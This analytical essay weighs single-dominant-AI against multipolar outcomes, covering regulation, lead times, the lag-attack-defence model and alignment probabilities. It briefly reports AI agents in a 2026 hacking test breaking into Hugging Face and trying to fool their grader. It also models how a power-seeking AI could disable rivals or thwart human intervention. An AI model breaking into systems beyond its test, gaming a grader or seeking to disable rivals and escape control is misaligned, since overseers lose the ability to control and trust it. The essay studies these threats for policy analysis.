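# One dominant AI or many: singleton and plural outcomes, and the risk that regulation protects one developer's lead

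## What are singleton and plural outcomes, and how does regulation bear on them?

A singleton is a world order in which one decision-making agency holds effective control at the highest level and can prevent any threat to its rule. A plural outcome, which much of the literature calls multipolar, is a lasting situation in which several AI systems, developers or countries hold power and none can overrule the rest. Researchers who expect AI to outperform people at most cognitive work use these terms when asking who would hold power once it does.

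The question entered American politics in 2026 through a dispute over regulation. In September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for rules to slow all US frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Critics replied that such rules would protect established companies, including Anthropic, from newer and smaller competitors. The American Conservative made this argument in *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*.

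### Bostrom's definition

The term "singleton" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) says that the agency at the top can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. The definition doesn't specify who or what the agency is, so a singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine so powerful that nobody could thwart its plans. Bostrom would also count a world with no ruler if all advanced cultures came to accept the same values, or if a moral code spread everywhere because its followers rewarded one another for keeping it. An ordinary world government would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach of Earth.

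The term is also neutral about value, since singletons, Bostrom writes, "could be good, bad, or neutral". All of them would be able to solve global coordination problems, and this is his main reason for thinking a good one worth having. It could end arms races, which are costly even when no war follows. It could also prevent a state or small group from using a decisive technological lead to harm everyone else. That use of a lead is roughly what people now fear when they talk about a singleton.

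Bostrom's chief argument against a singleton is that a bad one would have no neighbours. When an ordinary state goes bad, its neighbours may overtake it, invade it, take in its emigrants or show its people a better example. He adds that surveillance and other security technologies might let a singleton last for ever. That would be lock-in, a state of affairs that those who live under it can no longer change. He still thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth would eventually form a singleton.

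### Decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, considered how an AI project might form a singleton. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, asks whether one project will attain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination, and whether it will then use that advantage to form a singleton.

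The questions are separate because whoever holds a decisive advantage may choose not to use it. A reader of Grace's summary offered the United States in 1945 as a close example, since it alone had atomic bombs and did not try to conquer the world with them. Another reader doubted that this advantage was decisive, because the Soviet Union had just recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany.

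Later writers define the term differently. Takahashi (2018), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, requires effective countermeasures against every possible move by the opponents, and argues that being slightly faster or cleverer would not be enough. Many prediction problems get harder so quickly that a large increase in computing power improves foresight only slightly, so the leader would need orders of magnitude more computing power than anyone else. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) applies the term to countries, defining it as the ability to secure preferred outcomes "across all levers of power" and to keep that position indefinitely. The paper considers it deeply uncertain whether this is technically possible, but notes that the prospect might alarm foreign governments anyway.

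The usual reason to expect such a large advantage from software is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Bostrom traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who reasoned in 1965 that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design even better machines. *Radical Optionality* describes an early version as already under way, citing reports from engineers at some leading laboratories that current AI systems write most of the code for the next generation.

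A lead is the time by which the most advanced developer is ahead of the next one. When progress is faster, the same lead produces a larger gap in capability. Suppose, for illustration, that AI capability doubles every six months on some scale. A rival three months behind then has about 70% of the leader's level. If capability instead doubles every two weeks, three months is six and a half doublings, and the leader has about ninety times the rival's level. As Grace summarizes the argument, if progress accelerates, a project that starts just behind may still be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence.

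Sceptics reject this step. In a dissent that Grace prints alongside her summary, the AI researcher Paul Christiano observes that new technologies usually spread before a small group can use them to dominate, so the case for a decisive advantage must rest on something unusual about AI. He grants that an abrupt jump in productivity would qualify but thinks one is unlikely. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that very advanced AI might give its owner a decisive advantage over rivals who still had today's systems, but not over rivals one step behind.

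The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein have built a formal model of the contest, based on how long attack and defence take and the lag between rivals. They call an outcome unipolar when a single superintelligence shapes the future and multipolar when several do. *Superintelligence 17*, from the same reading group as Grace's summary, defines multipolar more loosely: no single agent takes over the world.

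Under that looser definition, a multipolar world may be temporary. Takahashi distinguishes two cases. In the first, treaties or politics hold back the strongest AI, so a singleton could still arise if they failed. In the second, which he calls an ecosystem, AI stops improving before any system can reach a decisive advantage. The difference matters a lot to anyone who wants a plural outcome to last.

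### One or many of what?

Arguments about polarity often conflate three questions that can have different answers: how many AI systems hold power, how many developers do, and how many states do. In the table, a misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend.

| Situation | AI systems | Developers | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company runs millions of copies of one model for its own ends | One, in many copies | One | Many, while governments can still overrule the company |
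| One company leases that model to customers around the world | One model, serving many different aims | One | Many |
| One government directs five AI companies | Five or more | Five in name | One, if no other state has comparable AI |
| A misaligned AI defeats all its rivals | One | None | None |

The first row worries people who study coups. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a warning by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar that, in the extreme, a single person could have millions of superintelligent systems helping them to seize power. Because those systems would all serve one person, it would be absurd to count them as millions of independent powers. If the same company leases its model out, however, power can be spread among many parties even though the technology is the same. Grace notes that an AI could be more capable, across all its copies, than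 the rest of humanity together and still hold no decisive advantage, because the copies work for different parties. She thinks new technologies usually turn out this way.

A count of companies also doesn't show how many of them are independent. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, recount that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and that the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next one. The government lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations. These restrictions fell far short of directing the companies, but they suggest that in an emergency several American developers might act as one, under the US government's control. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) raises the further possibility that governments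 in an AI race would nationalise AI developers.

The reverse mistake is to assume that a small group shares its country's advantage. In the exchange about the atomic bomb, Grace allowed that the United States might have dominated the world that way, but noted that any small group involved would have found it hard to do so. Current scenarios are also ambiguous about who would dominate. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* objects that most forecasts of early, very capable AI are unipolar, and it describes two very different kinds. In the hopeful kind, a government works closely with the AI companies or nationalises them, and in the bad kind, an AI escapes human control.

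### The thesis in three steps

The argument that connects all this to regulation is short:

1. Plural outcomes are safer than a singleton.
2. Some regulation widens the leading developer's advantage.
3. So some regulation raises the risk of a singleton.

The technologist and writer Ramez Naam contrasts two visions of a safe future with AI. In the first, which he calls Singleton, the most trustworthy people happen to be the first to build a superintelligent AI, and everyone's safety depends on how well they designed it. In the second, which he calls Plural, almost everyone has access to powerful AI from many sources, and safety comes from many holders of power checking one another. Naam prefers Plural because over-concentrated power caused some of the last century's greatest catastrophes, while the fear of runaway AI, he says, draws largely on thought experiments. He would therefore put the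 burden of proof on those who think AI is too dangerous for a plural world.

Naam's argument is strong when applied to dictatorships but weaker when applied to AI. His Singleton is much narrower than Bostrom's because it excludes a democratic world republic. His Plural requires that ordinary people have access to AI, which a world of three rival companies might not provide, so evidence that his Plural is safe is not automatically evidence that such a world would be.

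Naam's remark about thought experiments is also less convincing now that there has been a real incident, though one far short of world domination. The American Conservative, which is critical of AI regulation, reports that during a test of their hacking skill in July 2026, OpenAI's agents worked together to break into Hugging Face, a platform that AI developers share, and then tried to fool the automated grader. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also prefer plural outcomes, but only tentatively. They concede that persistent conflict among AI systems could make a singleton the safer gamble.

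Step 2 uses two terms from economics and political science. A moat is any lasting barrier that keeps competitors from catching up with a leading firm or entering its market. Regulatory capture occurs when rules or regulators come to serve the regulated industry, or its largest firms, instead of the public. This can happen without bad faith. R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* describes anxious lawmakers who lack expertise and so turn for help to the firms they mean to regulate. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) adds that a large company can easily absorb the fixed cost of an audit but a startup cannot.

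Townhall expects Meta's open-weight models to suffer the most damage. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run and modify it. This makes such models a cheap source of competition and hard to recall. Anthropic and OpenAI would profit from a barrier to competitors, while Meta would benefit financially if there were none. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, has accused advocates of these rules of wanting a cartel. Even if he is right about some of their motives, that doesn't settle whether the audits would make AI safer.

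A rule can also burden the leading developer most. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that frontier AI statutes should regulate large developers as companies rather than particular models or uses. H.R. 9925, a bill now before the US House, applies its most demanding duty only to the very largest developers. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a newsletter essay wary of the bill, acknowledges this and focuses its criticism on the market for safety assessors, where a shortage could have the same effect as a ban.

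Step 3 predates the current dispute, since Grace's summary of Bostrom already lists regulation among the factors that affect the gap between the first project and the second. Townhall puts the gap between the best closed models and Meta's open ones at about four months. Regulatory protection would therefore affect who holds world power only if it greatly lengthened that lead or if rapid self-improvement made a short lead sufficient. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes one way the leader could make a temporary lead permanent, by buying up rare minerals, semiconductor materials and sites for power stations before others grasp their value.

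The argument also has a gap, because step 1 is mostly about AI systems, or people's access to them, whereas step 2 is about companies. A company with a protected lead still answers to a government, and it becomes a singleton only if it can overrule that government and every other. Alternatively, the government or the company's own AI may take over the lead. Each of these possibilities needs its own argument.

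Regulation might make a singleton more likely without protecting any company, if it gave one state control over every developer that mattered. The claim that regulation "raises the risk" also leaves out by how much. A rule could slightly raise the chance of a singleton while greatly lowering the chance that the leading AI is misaligned, so someone might accept all three steps of the argument and still support the rule.

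### The main objections

Competition among many developers or states can become a race in which everyone neglects safety. *Against racing to AGI* warns that a country afraid of falling behind might resort to sabotage or even missile strikes. Wide access to AI also equips people who want to do harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) considers neither concentration nor diffusion automatically safe, and asks whether anyone could monitor capabilities that had spread so widely. People might also lose control gradually, without a dominant AI or anyone intending harm, as competing organisations hand over more and more decisions to machines. Andrew Critch's 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* is about failures of this sort.

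The remaining objection is that markets concentrate AI power without help from regulators. *The AI Risk Spectrum* holds that advantages in data and computing power reinforce themselves, and an essay from the Civitas Institute, which favours lighter regulation, acknowledges that market consolidation can also keep out competitors. If the leader would pull away anyway, repealing safety rules would do little to preserve a plural outcome. Ramzanali and Lenhart go further and blame the concentration of earlier technology markets on the failure to regulate them. They want Congress to create an expert agency that would both require safety tests and encourage competition.

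## How likely is one developer or AI system to pull away from all others?

An AI system could pull away from all others by disabling its rivals or by outgrowing them. A company could do so without any fighting if its competitors could no longer afford to keep up. There is far more evidence about competition between AI companies, which leaves a record of prices, release dates and test scores. Nobody has seen powerful AI systems fight each other, so researchers can only model such conflicts.

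### The lag-attack-defence model

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat the conflict as a race between two AIs that both seek power and can improve themselves. The first has a reason to disable the second before it becomes a threat, and the second has a reason to protect itself in time. Four durations describe the race:

- **Takeoff time** is how long a new AI needs before it acts on its own and is able to plan and carry out an attack or a defence.
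- **Lag time** is how much later the second AI begins its takeoff.
- **Attack time** is how long an AI needs, after takeoff, to plan and carry out an attack.
- **Defence time** is how long it needs, after takeoff, to plan and carry out a defence.

An attack, in this model, permanently disempowers any rival that has no defence in place. Counting from the start of the first AI's takeoff, its attack lands after takeoff time plus attack time. The second AI's defence is ready after lag time plus takeoff time plus defence time. The outcome is unipolar if the attack comes first:

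takeoff + attack < lag + takeoff + defence

Takeoff time is on both sides, so it cancels:

attack < lag + defence

A takeoff of ten years therefore gives the same result as a takeoff of ten days, provided both AIs take equally long and the other durations don't change. This is surprising, because much of the argument about singletons has been about the speed of takeoff. In practice the other durations probably would change. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein note that an AI that was already superintelligent at the end of its takeoff would attack and defend faster.

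The first AI wins if its attack takes less time than the lag and the defence combined. This favours the attacker, since a defender that works just as fast still starts late. The attack can succeed even if it takes longer than either the lag or the defence alone. For example, a ten-day attack beats a lag of eight days plus a defence of five.

Nobody knows these durations, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein show how to work with guesses. Their example is a person who expects the lag to last months and attacks and defences to take days. This person sees a 92% chance that the lag or the defence will outlast the attack, so they should consider a unipolar outcome at least 92% likely. In the remaining 8% of cases, the attack takes longest and the outcome depends on the exact durations.

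They also work two cases in which each duration follows a normal distribution. The table gives means, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Case | Lag | Attack | Defence | Lag + defence − attack | Probability of a unipolar outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long lag, quick attack | 60 (3) | 6 (1) | 3 (1) | 57 (3.3) | about 1 |
| Short lag, slow attack | 15 (3) | 30 (3) | 3 (1) | −12 (4.4) | about 0.003 |

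The outcome is unipolar when the quantity in the fifth column is above zero. Its mean comes from adding and subtracting the other means, and its standard deviation is the square root of the sum of the other standard deviations squared, for example √(9 + 9 + 1) ≈ 4.4. With the long lag, the mean is about 17 standard deviations above zero, so the attacker is practically certain to win. With the slow attack, the mean is 2.75 standard deviations below zero, so under a normal distribution the attacker wins about three times in a thousand.

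These inputs are illustrative, and their standard deviations are much smaller than current knowledge justifies. Tripling all the standard deviations leaves the long-lag result near 1 but raises the slow-attack result from 0.3% to about 18%.

The slow-attack case also depends on how quickly the AIs work. If both worked twice as fast while the lag stayed at 15, the attack would take 15 and the lag plus the defence would take 16.5, so the first AI would now usually win. Faster AIs therefore favour the leader if the lag depends on something slower, such as the months a company needs to train its next model. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest slowing AIs down by limiting the resources they can reach. With an attack of 100, a defence of 50 and a lag of 51, the attacker just wins. If scarcity makes the attack and the defence each take 50% longer, the attacker needs 150 and the defender is ready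 after 126.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein draw on cybersecurity research to make a provisional case that defence takes longer than attack. Suppose a system has a hundred unknown flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find one at random. 99 times in 100, the defender will have fixed a different flaw and the attack will succeed. The defender gains the advantage only when it can find and fix nearly all the flaws.

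AI might bring that closer. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, and that OpenAI offers the model only to approved security customers. This helps defenders if they fix the flaws before someone else's model finds them.

### When the AIs can choose

The simple model has the AIs attack and defend automatically. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then let them weigh the consequences. If *p* is the leading AI's own estimate of its chance of winning, it attacks when

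*p* × (value of winning) + (1 − *p*) × (value of failing) > value of not attacking

Suppose an AI values winning at 100, leaving its rival alone at 60 and a failed attack at 50. It will attack if it thinks its chance of winning is above 20%. If retaliation lowered the value of a failed attack to −100, it would need a chance above 80%. If failing were no worse than leaving the rival alone, any chance of winning would be enough. An AI that gained little from ruling alone would also be more reluctant to attack. If it valued winning at only 65, with the other values as at first, it would need a chance above 67%.

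The second AI has a much easier choice, because an attack while it is undefended would end all its plans. It will build defences if it sees even a small chance of finishing them in time. It could instead strike first, but that works only if its lag behind the leader plus its attack time is shorter than the leader's defence time, and the leader might disable it while it prepares.

Attacking looks worse to an AI that doesn't know whether it leads. Suppose an attack takes one month and a defence two, and the AI knows that six months separate it from its rival but thinks it equally likely to be ahead or behind. If it is ahead, it wins easily, because its attack is ready after one month and the rival's defence only after eight. If it is behind, its attack is ready seven months after the rival starts, long after the rival's defence, and the rival may well have attacked it already. An AI that knew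 it was ahead would be sure to win, but this one has only an even chance, and losing may mean destruction.

Having many rivals makes it even harder to become a singleton, because the attacker must defeat all of them. An AI with a 90% chance of defeating each rival would defeat all five of five rivals 59% of the time, and all ten of ten rivals 35% of the time, if the contests were independent. It would also have to divide its resources among them, and any survivors could punish it.

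But the contests might not be independent. AIs that run on similar software may share a weakness, so one method of attack could defeat them all. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore want the population of AIs to be varied as well as large. They add that a larger population makes it harder for people to detect dangerous AIs or to agree not to build them, so they recommend more AI projects only with reservations.

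### Which assumptions matter most

The simple model rests on eight assumptions. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein work out what happens without the first four in the table, but only sketch what happens without the other four.

| Assumption | What changes without it |
|---|---|
| The first AI can only attack and the second can only defend | Little, since each would usually choose that role anyway |
| Both act automatically, as soon as they can | A high cost of failure can deter an attack |
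| Each AI knows whether it leads | Uncertainty favours defence |
| There are only two AIs | A singleton must defeat every rival |
| A finished defence always works, and without one an attack always succeeds | Relative strength begins to matter |
| There is only one round | Survivors could try again |
| Neither AI knows what the other has decided | Preparing an attack may prompt the rival to defend |
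| The AIs cannot settle the conflict by bargaining | An agreement might let both survive |

They also assume that both AIs need the same time for takeoff. If a follower could copy the leader's methods and take off faster, takeoff time would no longer cancel out, and the follower might make up the whole lag.

The result about takeoff depends on the assumption about finished defences. If the stronger side is merely more likely to win, the size of the leader's advantage when the fight starts matters. Bostrom gives the example of a one-year takeoff in which most of the progress comes in the last three months. A project with a six-month lead would reach strong superintelligence three months before its follower entered that final stretch. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that the shape of takeoff would then affect the outcome, and they leave open which assumption is more realistic.

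Bargaining is a harder problem. War is destructive, so two rational opponents should usually prefer a settlement that reflects their relative strength. The political scientist James Fearon identified two obstacles to a settlement. The sides may hide or exaggerate their strength, and they may be unable to trust each other's promises. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect both problems between AIs, partly because a leading AI that had just won concessions would still gain from attacking later. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* makes a similar case about conflict between AI and people, citing how hard it is to measure what an AI can do and to understand how it works.

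This creates a difficulty for their proposal that AIs should know less about each other's capabilities because an unsure attacker is less likely to attack. If AIs can bargain, that uncertainty is one of the reasons bargaining fails. Even a successful bargain would not guarantee a plural outcome, since the weaker AI might agree to obey the stronger one.

The model's most serious omission is how people would respond. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein set aside the possibility that humans detect and disable a dangerous AI, and they call its feasibility an open question. Yet a company whose AI had been disabled could restore it from an offline copy, and a government could cut the power to the attacker's data centres. To disable a rival permanently, the attacker would also have to stop people from doing these things, which could take much longer than breaking into a computer system. The model is therefore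 more useful for deciding what to measure than for estimating how likely a singleton is.

### Is AI a natural monopoly?

One company could also pull ahead through ordinary business, for instance if AI is a natural monopoly. In a natural monopoly, a single firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two firms could.

The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue that AI may fit this description. Training a frontier model is very expensive but answering a question with it is cheap, so a company's average cost per answer falls as it gains customers. Customers also produce data that the company can use to improve its model, which attracts more customers. An early lead might then grow until nobody could challenge it.

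Goldstein, who also co-authored the lag-attack-defence model, and Salib (2026) reject both parts of this argument in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, an essay for the Minnesota Law Review. On cost, they argue that the market is large enough to pay for several models like GPT-5. GPT-5 may have cost about $1 billion to train, and they put the cost of answering ChatGPT's users at perhaps $5 billion, against more than $13 billion in expected revenue for OpenAI in 2025. They admit that frontier companies still lose a lot of money, which they attribute mainly to investment in research and growth. If they are wrong about that, or if investors lose patience, fewer companies may be able to stay at the frontier.

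They also argue that following closely behind the leader is cheap. OpenAI spent over $100 million on training GPT-4. In late 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending just over $5 million on training V3, a much better model. The cost of reaching a given level of capability halves about every eight months. Capability also rises slowly with computing power, so a company that spends far less than the leader can build a model nearly as good.

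A cost that halves every eight months falls by only about 40% in six months, so this trend alone does not make a six-month-old frontier model cheap to reproduce. V3 is better evidence, because it was also only slightly behind OpenAI's best model at the time. Critics object that the $5 million figure excludes the cost of the research behind V3. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure excludes research too, and that other developers can now reuse DeepSeek's research.

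Goldstein and Salib's answer on data is more convincing. Developers now improve their models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems with checkable answers and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct ones. Well-designed problems matter more for this than having many customers. Too much training on customers' preferences can even do harm, as OpenAI found in 2025 when one of its models became too flattering. Goldstein and Salib accept that customer data might matter again if AIs had to learn practical trades, such as an electrician's, by directing people at work.

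Prices have fallen as they would in a competitive market. OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads) for its o3 model, and $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5. Newcomers have also overtaken established companies. OpenAI and Anthropic passed Google, which looked like the obvious future monopolist in 2017, when its researchers invented the design that underlies today's language models.

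The essay makes a good case against monopoly in the market for AI models, but this is weaker evidence against a singleton, because a market can stay competitive until one AI becomes able to disable the others. A competitor six months behind still keeps the leader's prices down. In the lag-attack-defence model, the same six months would let the leader disable that competitor, unless the attack took longer than that.

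Goldstein and Salib also leave out the markets that supply AI companies, though they concede that some of these are much more concentrated. ASML makes the machines that print advanced chips, TSMC manufactures the chips, and Nvidia has had a near-monopoly in AI chips, although Google, AMD and Intel are challenging it. A dominant chip supplier doesn't by itself help one AI developer against another, because it can sell to all of them. But a developer could gain an advantage if the supplier favoured it or if it was rich enough to buy most of the supply. Developers are already raising very large sums. Goldstein and Salib cite reports from February 2026 of a $110 billion funding round for OpenAI, with money from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, and a $30 billion round for Anthropic.

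### Who leads in late 2026, and by how much

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into one measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* adds that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024 and that the median model led for about seven weeks.

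These figures are for individual models, so a lead also ends when a company replaces its own best model. Companies may therefore stay ahead for longer than seven weeks. Still, no company seems to have been clearly ahead in November 2026. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagship models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI between 9 and 18 November. PYMNTS reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combined measure. But on Arena, where people vote on answers without knowing which model wrote them, Carbon was first and Fable 5.2 seventh in the week of 16 to 22 November.

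Open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed models. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that the lag on Epoch's index has averaged four months since January 2026, up from three months in Epoch's October 2025 study. The average gap was eight points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. DeepSeek estimated that its open V4 model was three to six months behind, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

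The gap between American and Chinese developers looks small on Arena. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report from a Chinese technology site, put Carbon at 1527 points in one week of November and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, at 1488. Under the usual formula for such ratings, voters would prefer Carbon about 56% of the time. The 39-point gap had hardly changed in five weeks. IT之家's *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026) put Kimi K3 37 points behind the best American model. Kimi K3 nevertheless fell from 16th place to 22nd over those weeks as other developers released new models.

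However, Arena measures which answers people like, and a model that is much better at research or hacking may not write noticeably more pleasant answers. Public rankings can also miss a developer's most dangerous capabilities. For example, Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.2, a version of Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, only to organisations it has verified.

The leading American companies appear to be weeks or a few months apart, with open-weight models about four months behind. That is close competition by commercial standards. But if a powerful AI could disable its rivals within days, a lead of seven weeks would be more than enough, and a plural outcome would depend on deterrence or human intervention. The lag could also grow. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect it to shorten if many projects compete, but to lengthen if capability jumps suddenly and unpredictably.

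### Would AI research done by AI widen a lead?

A short lead becomes more dangerous if AI speeds up AI research. Suppose a follower is on the same path as the leader but three months behind, and the first doubling of capability takes six months.

- If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, the leader is four times as capable as the follower after 11 months, and the gap keeps growing.
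- If every doubling takes six months, the leader stays about 41% ahead.
- If each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, the leader's advantage is down to about 9% after three and a half years.

The chance that one developer or AI system pulls away depends on whether better AI speeds up research faster than the remaining problems get harder. Self-improvement can occur but fade out if each advance makes the next one only slightly easier to find.

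In all three cases the follower remains exactly three months behind. This lag grows only if the leader has something its followers lack, such as more chips or an AI researcher it keeps for its own use. It shrinks if followers can copy the leader's discoveries, as DeepSeek's success suggests they often can.

AI already does a good deal of this research. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings, and the share of work that AI leads doesn't measure how much faster the work goes. If that 26% had taken up 26% of everyone's working time and now took none, and the rest went no faster, research would speed up by only about 35%. Under the same assumptions, research would go ten times as fast at 90%, so most of the acceleration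 would come late, when AI took over the last tasks that hold up the others.

Limited computing power may be one of the things that slow a leading developer or AI system, because AI researchers have to train models to test their ideas. In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, Millidge (2026) argues that hardware limits and diminishing returns to intelligence make a plural outcome more likely, and that weaker AIs would form coalitions against a dominant one. But if hardware is the limit, the developer with the most chips has the advantage, which makes the concentration of capital and chip supply more worrying.

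There is little sign so far that leads are compounding. Leads on Epoch's index have been short, and three companies released flagship models within ten days of each other in November. The lag of open-weight models grew from three months to four, but the change is small and could have other causes. This isn't strong evidence about the future, since AI led hardly any of Anthropic's research until 2026. If leads did start to compound, public rankings might not show it at first, because a developer whose best model was speeding up the developer's research would have good reason not to release that model.

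## Do many AI systems protect people against a dangerous one?

If no AI system becomes dominant, people will live alongside several powerful ones, some of which may be misaligned. People's safety will then depend on how the other systems respond to a dangerous one. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect that having more systems will make people safer. The opposing view is that each additional system is another chance for something to go badly wrong.

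### One gamble or many

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein begin with a thought experiment in which each new AI that can plan and seek power has a ten percent chance of being aligned, meaning that its values match humanity's. If one AI defeats all the others, the winner has a ten percent chance of being aligned. If a large population of AIs survives, about ten percent of them will be aligned, and these can act as humanity's advocates. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think people are more likely to survive with some powerful allies than with a ten percent chance of an aligned ruler.

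They add that people might keep some influence even if most of the AIs were misaligned, as small states do by joining coalitions. But small states can offer their partners territory, votes or troops. People would at first control power stations, chip factories and courts, which could decide a close contest between two AIs. They would have less to offer as machines took over the work.

The thought experiment also relies on there being many AIs. If each of ten AIs has an independent 10% chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one is aligned is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, compared with 10% for a single AI. A hundred AIs would almost certainly include an aligned one, since the chance of having none is about 1 in 38,000. Three AIs would include one only 27% of the time, and three is closer to the number of companies now competing for the lead.

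The opposing argument treats each AI project as a draw from an urn that contains both aligned and misaligned systems. If one misaligned system is enough to cause a catastrophe, people should want as few draws as possible. Suppose safety research has gone well and each system has a 0.9 chance of being aligned. A single system is then misaligned with probability 0.1, but the probability that at least one of ten independent systems is misaligned is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, again about 0.65.

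More projects also give thieves more targets. Suppose a foreign intelligence service has a 30% chance of stealing the model of one well-guarded project. If it had to divide its effort among three projects, its chance against each might fall to 15%. It would still have a 39% chance of stealing at least one model, assuming the attempts were independent.

### How good would the protectors have to be?

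The two calculations are the same with the labels swapped, so we can't choose between them by arithmetic. The first assumes that one good system can protect people from all the bad ones, and the second that one bad system can defeat all the good ones. One intermediate assumption is a balance of power, in which people are safe if at least half of the systems are on their side. The table gives the probability that people are safe under each assumption, if each system turns out good or bad independently of the others.

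| Chance that each system is aligned | One system | Ten systems, one aligned system is enough | Ten systems, at least five must be aligned | Ten systems, all must be aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.002 | almost 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.999 | 0.62 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | almost 1 | 0.9999 | 0.35 |

The balance-of-power column shows that adding systems makes the likelier outcome even more likely. With ten systems, safety is almost certain if most turn out aligned and almost impossible if few do. In the second case, people would be better off relying on a single system. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's example assumes a pessimistic ten percent alignment rate, so their conclusion holds only if a small minority of aligned AIs can restrain a large majority. They require a "critical mass" of aligned systems but don't say how large it must be.

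It is possible to work out how reliable the protectors must be. Let *p* be the chance that a system is aligned, and *s* the chance that the others stop any given misaligned system before it does irreparable harm. With *n* systems, people are safe with a probability of about

(*p* + (1 − *p*) × *s*)ⁿ

With one system, people are safe only if it is aligned, which has probability *p*, because no other system could stop it. When *p* is 0.9, ten systems are as safe as one if *s*, the probability that a misaligned system is stopped, is about 0.9. The required *s* is about two thirds for three systems and one half for two. Roughly, *n* systems are safer than one only if fewer than one in *n* misaligned systems succeeds. When *p* is 0.1, ten systems need an *s* of about 0.8, counting cases with no aligned system as failures. That would be hard to reach, because misaligned systems would outnumber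 aligned ones nine to one on average.

There are reasons to think *s* would be low. A protector has to keep people alive, respect their laws and perhaps wait for their permission, while an attacker does not have to do any of these. People are easy to kill and, unlike software, cannot be restored from a backup. An AI might not need to kill many people if it could gain control by threatening a few officials.

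Aligned systems, however, would have the help of governments, companies and the public, and perhaps much more computing power than a system that had to hide. A careful developer could also raise *p* for everyone else. It might publish a reliable way to align AI, or show by experiment that ordinary training produces AIs that seek power, which would give other developers reason to be more careful. But a company might refuse to share such valuable research with its competitors, and a race between developers could lower *p*.

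An aligned leader also has to decide whether to disable its rivals while it can. If it doesn't, a misaligned follower gets time to catch up. If it disables them all to be safe, it becomes a singleton, and people have to hope they judged its values correctly.

### Are the draws independent?

The figure of 0.65 assumes that each system's alignment is independent of the others'. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much this kind of assumption can change the result. They consider ten safety techniques that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail once in ten billion cases. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail one time in ten, so the nine extra techniques add no protection.

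The same reasoning applies to AI systems. Suppose there is an even chance that one shared cause settles the alignment of all ten systems, and that otherwise each system's alignment is independent of the others. If each system has a 0.1 chance of being aligned, the chance of at least one ally falls from 0.65 under full independence to 0.38. The chance of at least one misaligned system falls by the same amount if each has a 0.9 chance of being aligned. Correlation therefore weakens both arguments. If a shared cause were certain to settle the alignment of all ten, the odds would be the same as with one system.

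Copies of one model have the same training, so a flaw in one is probably a flaw in all, although they may behave differently if their users give them different instructions, tools and memories. Models from different developers are more likely to differ, but developers train them on much of the same text. Dung and Mai note that one technique, which uses human ratings to steer a model towards better behaviour, is now a default part of training for many language models. After comparing seven alignment techniques, they tentatively conclude that the techniques share many failure modes.

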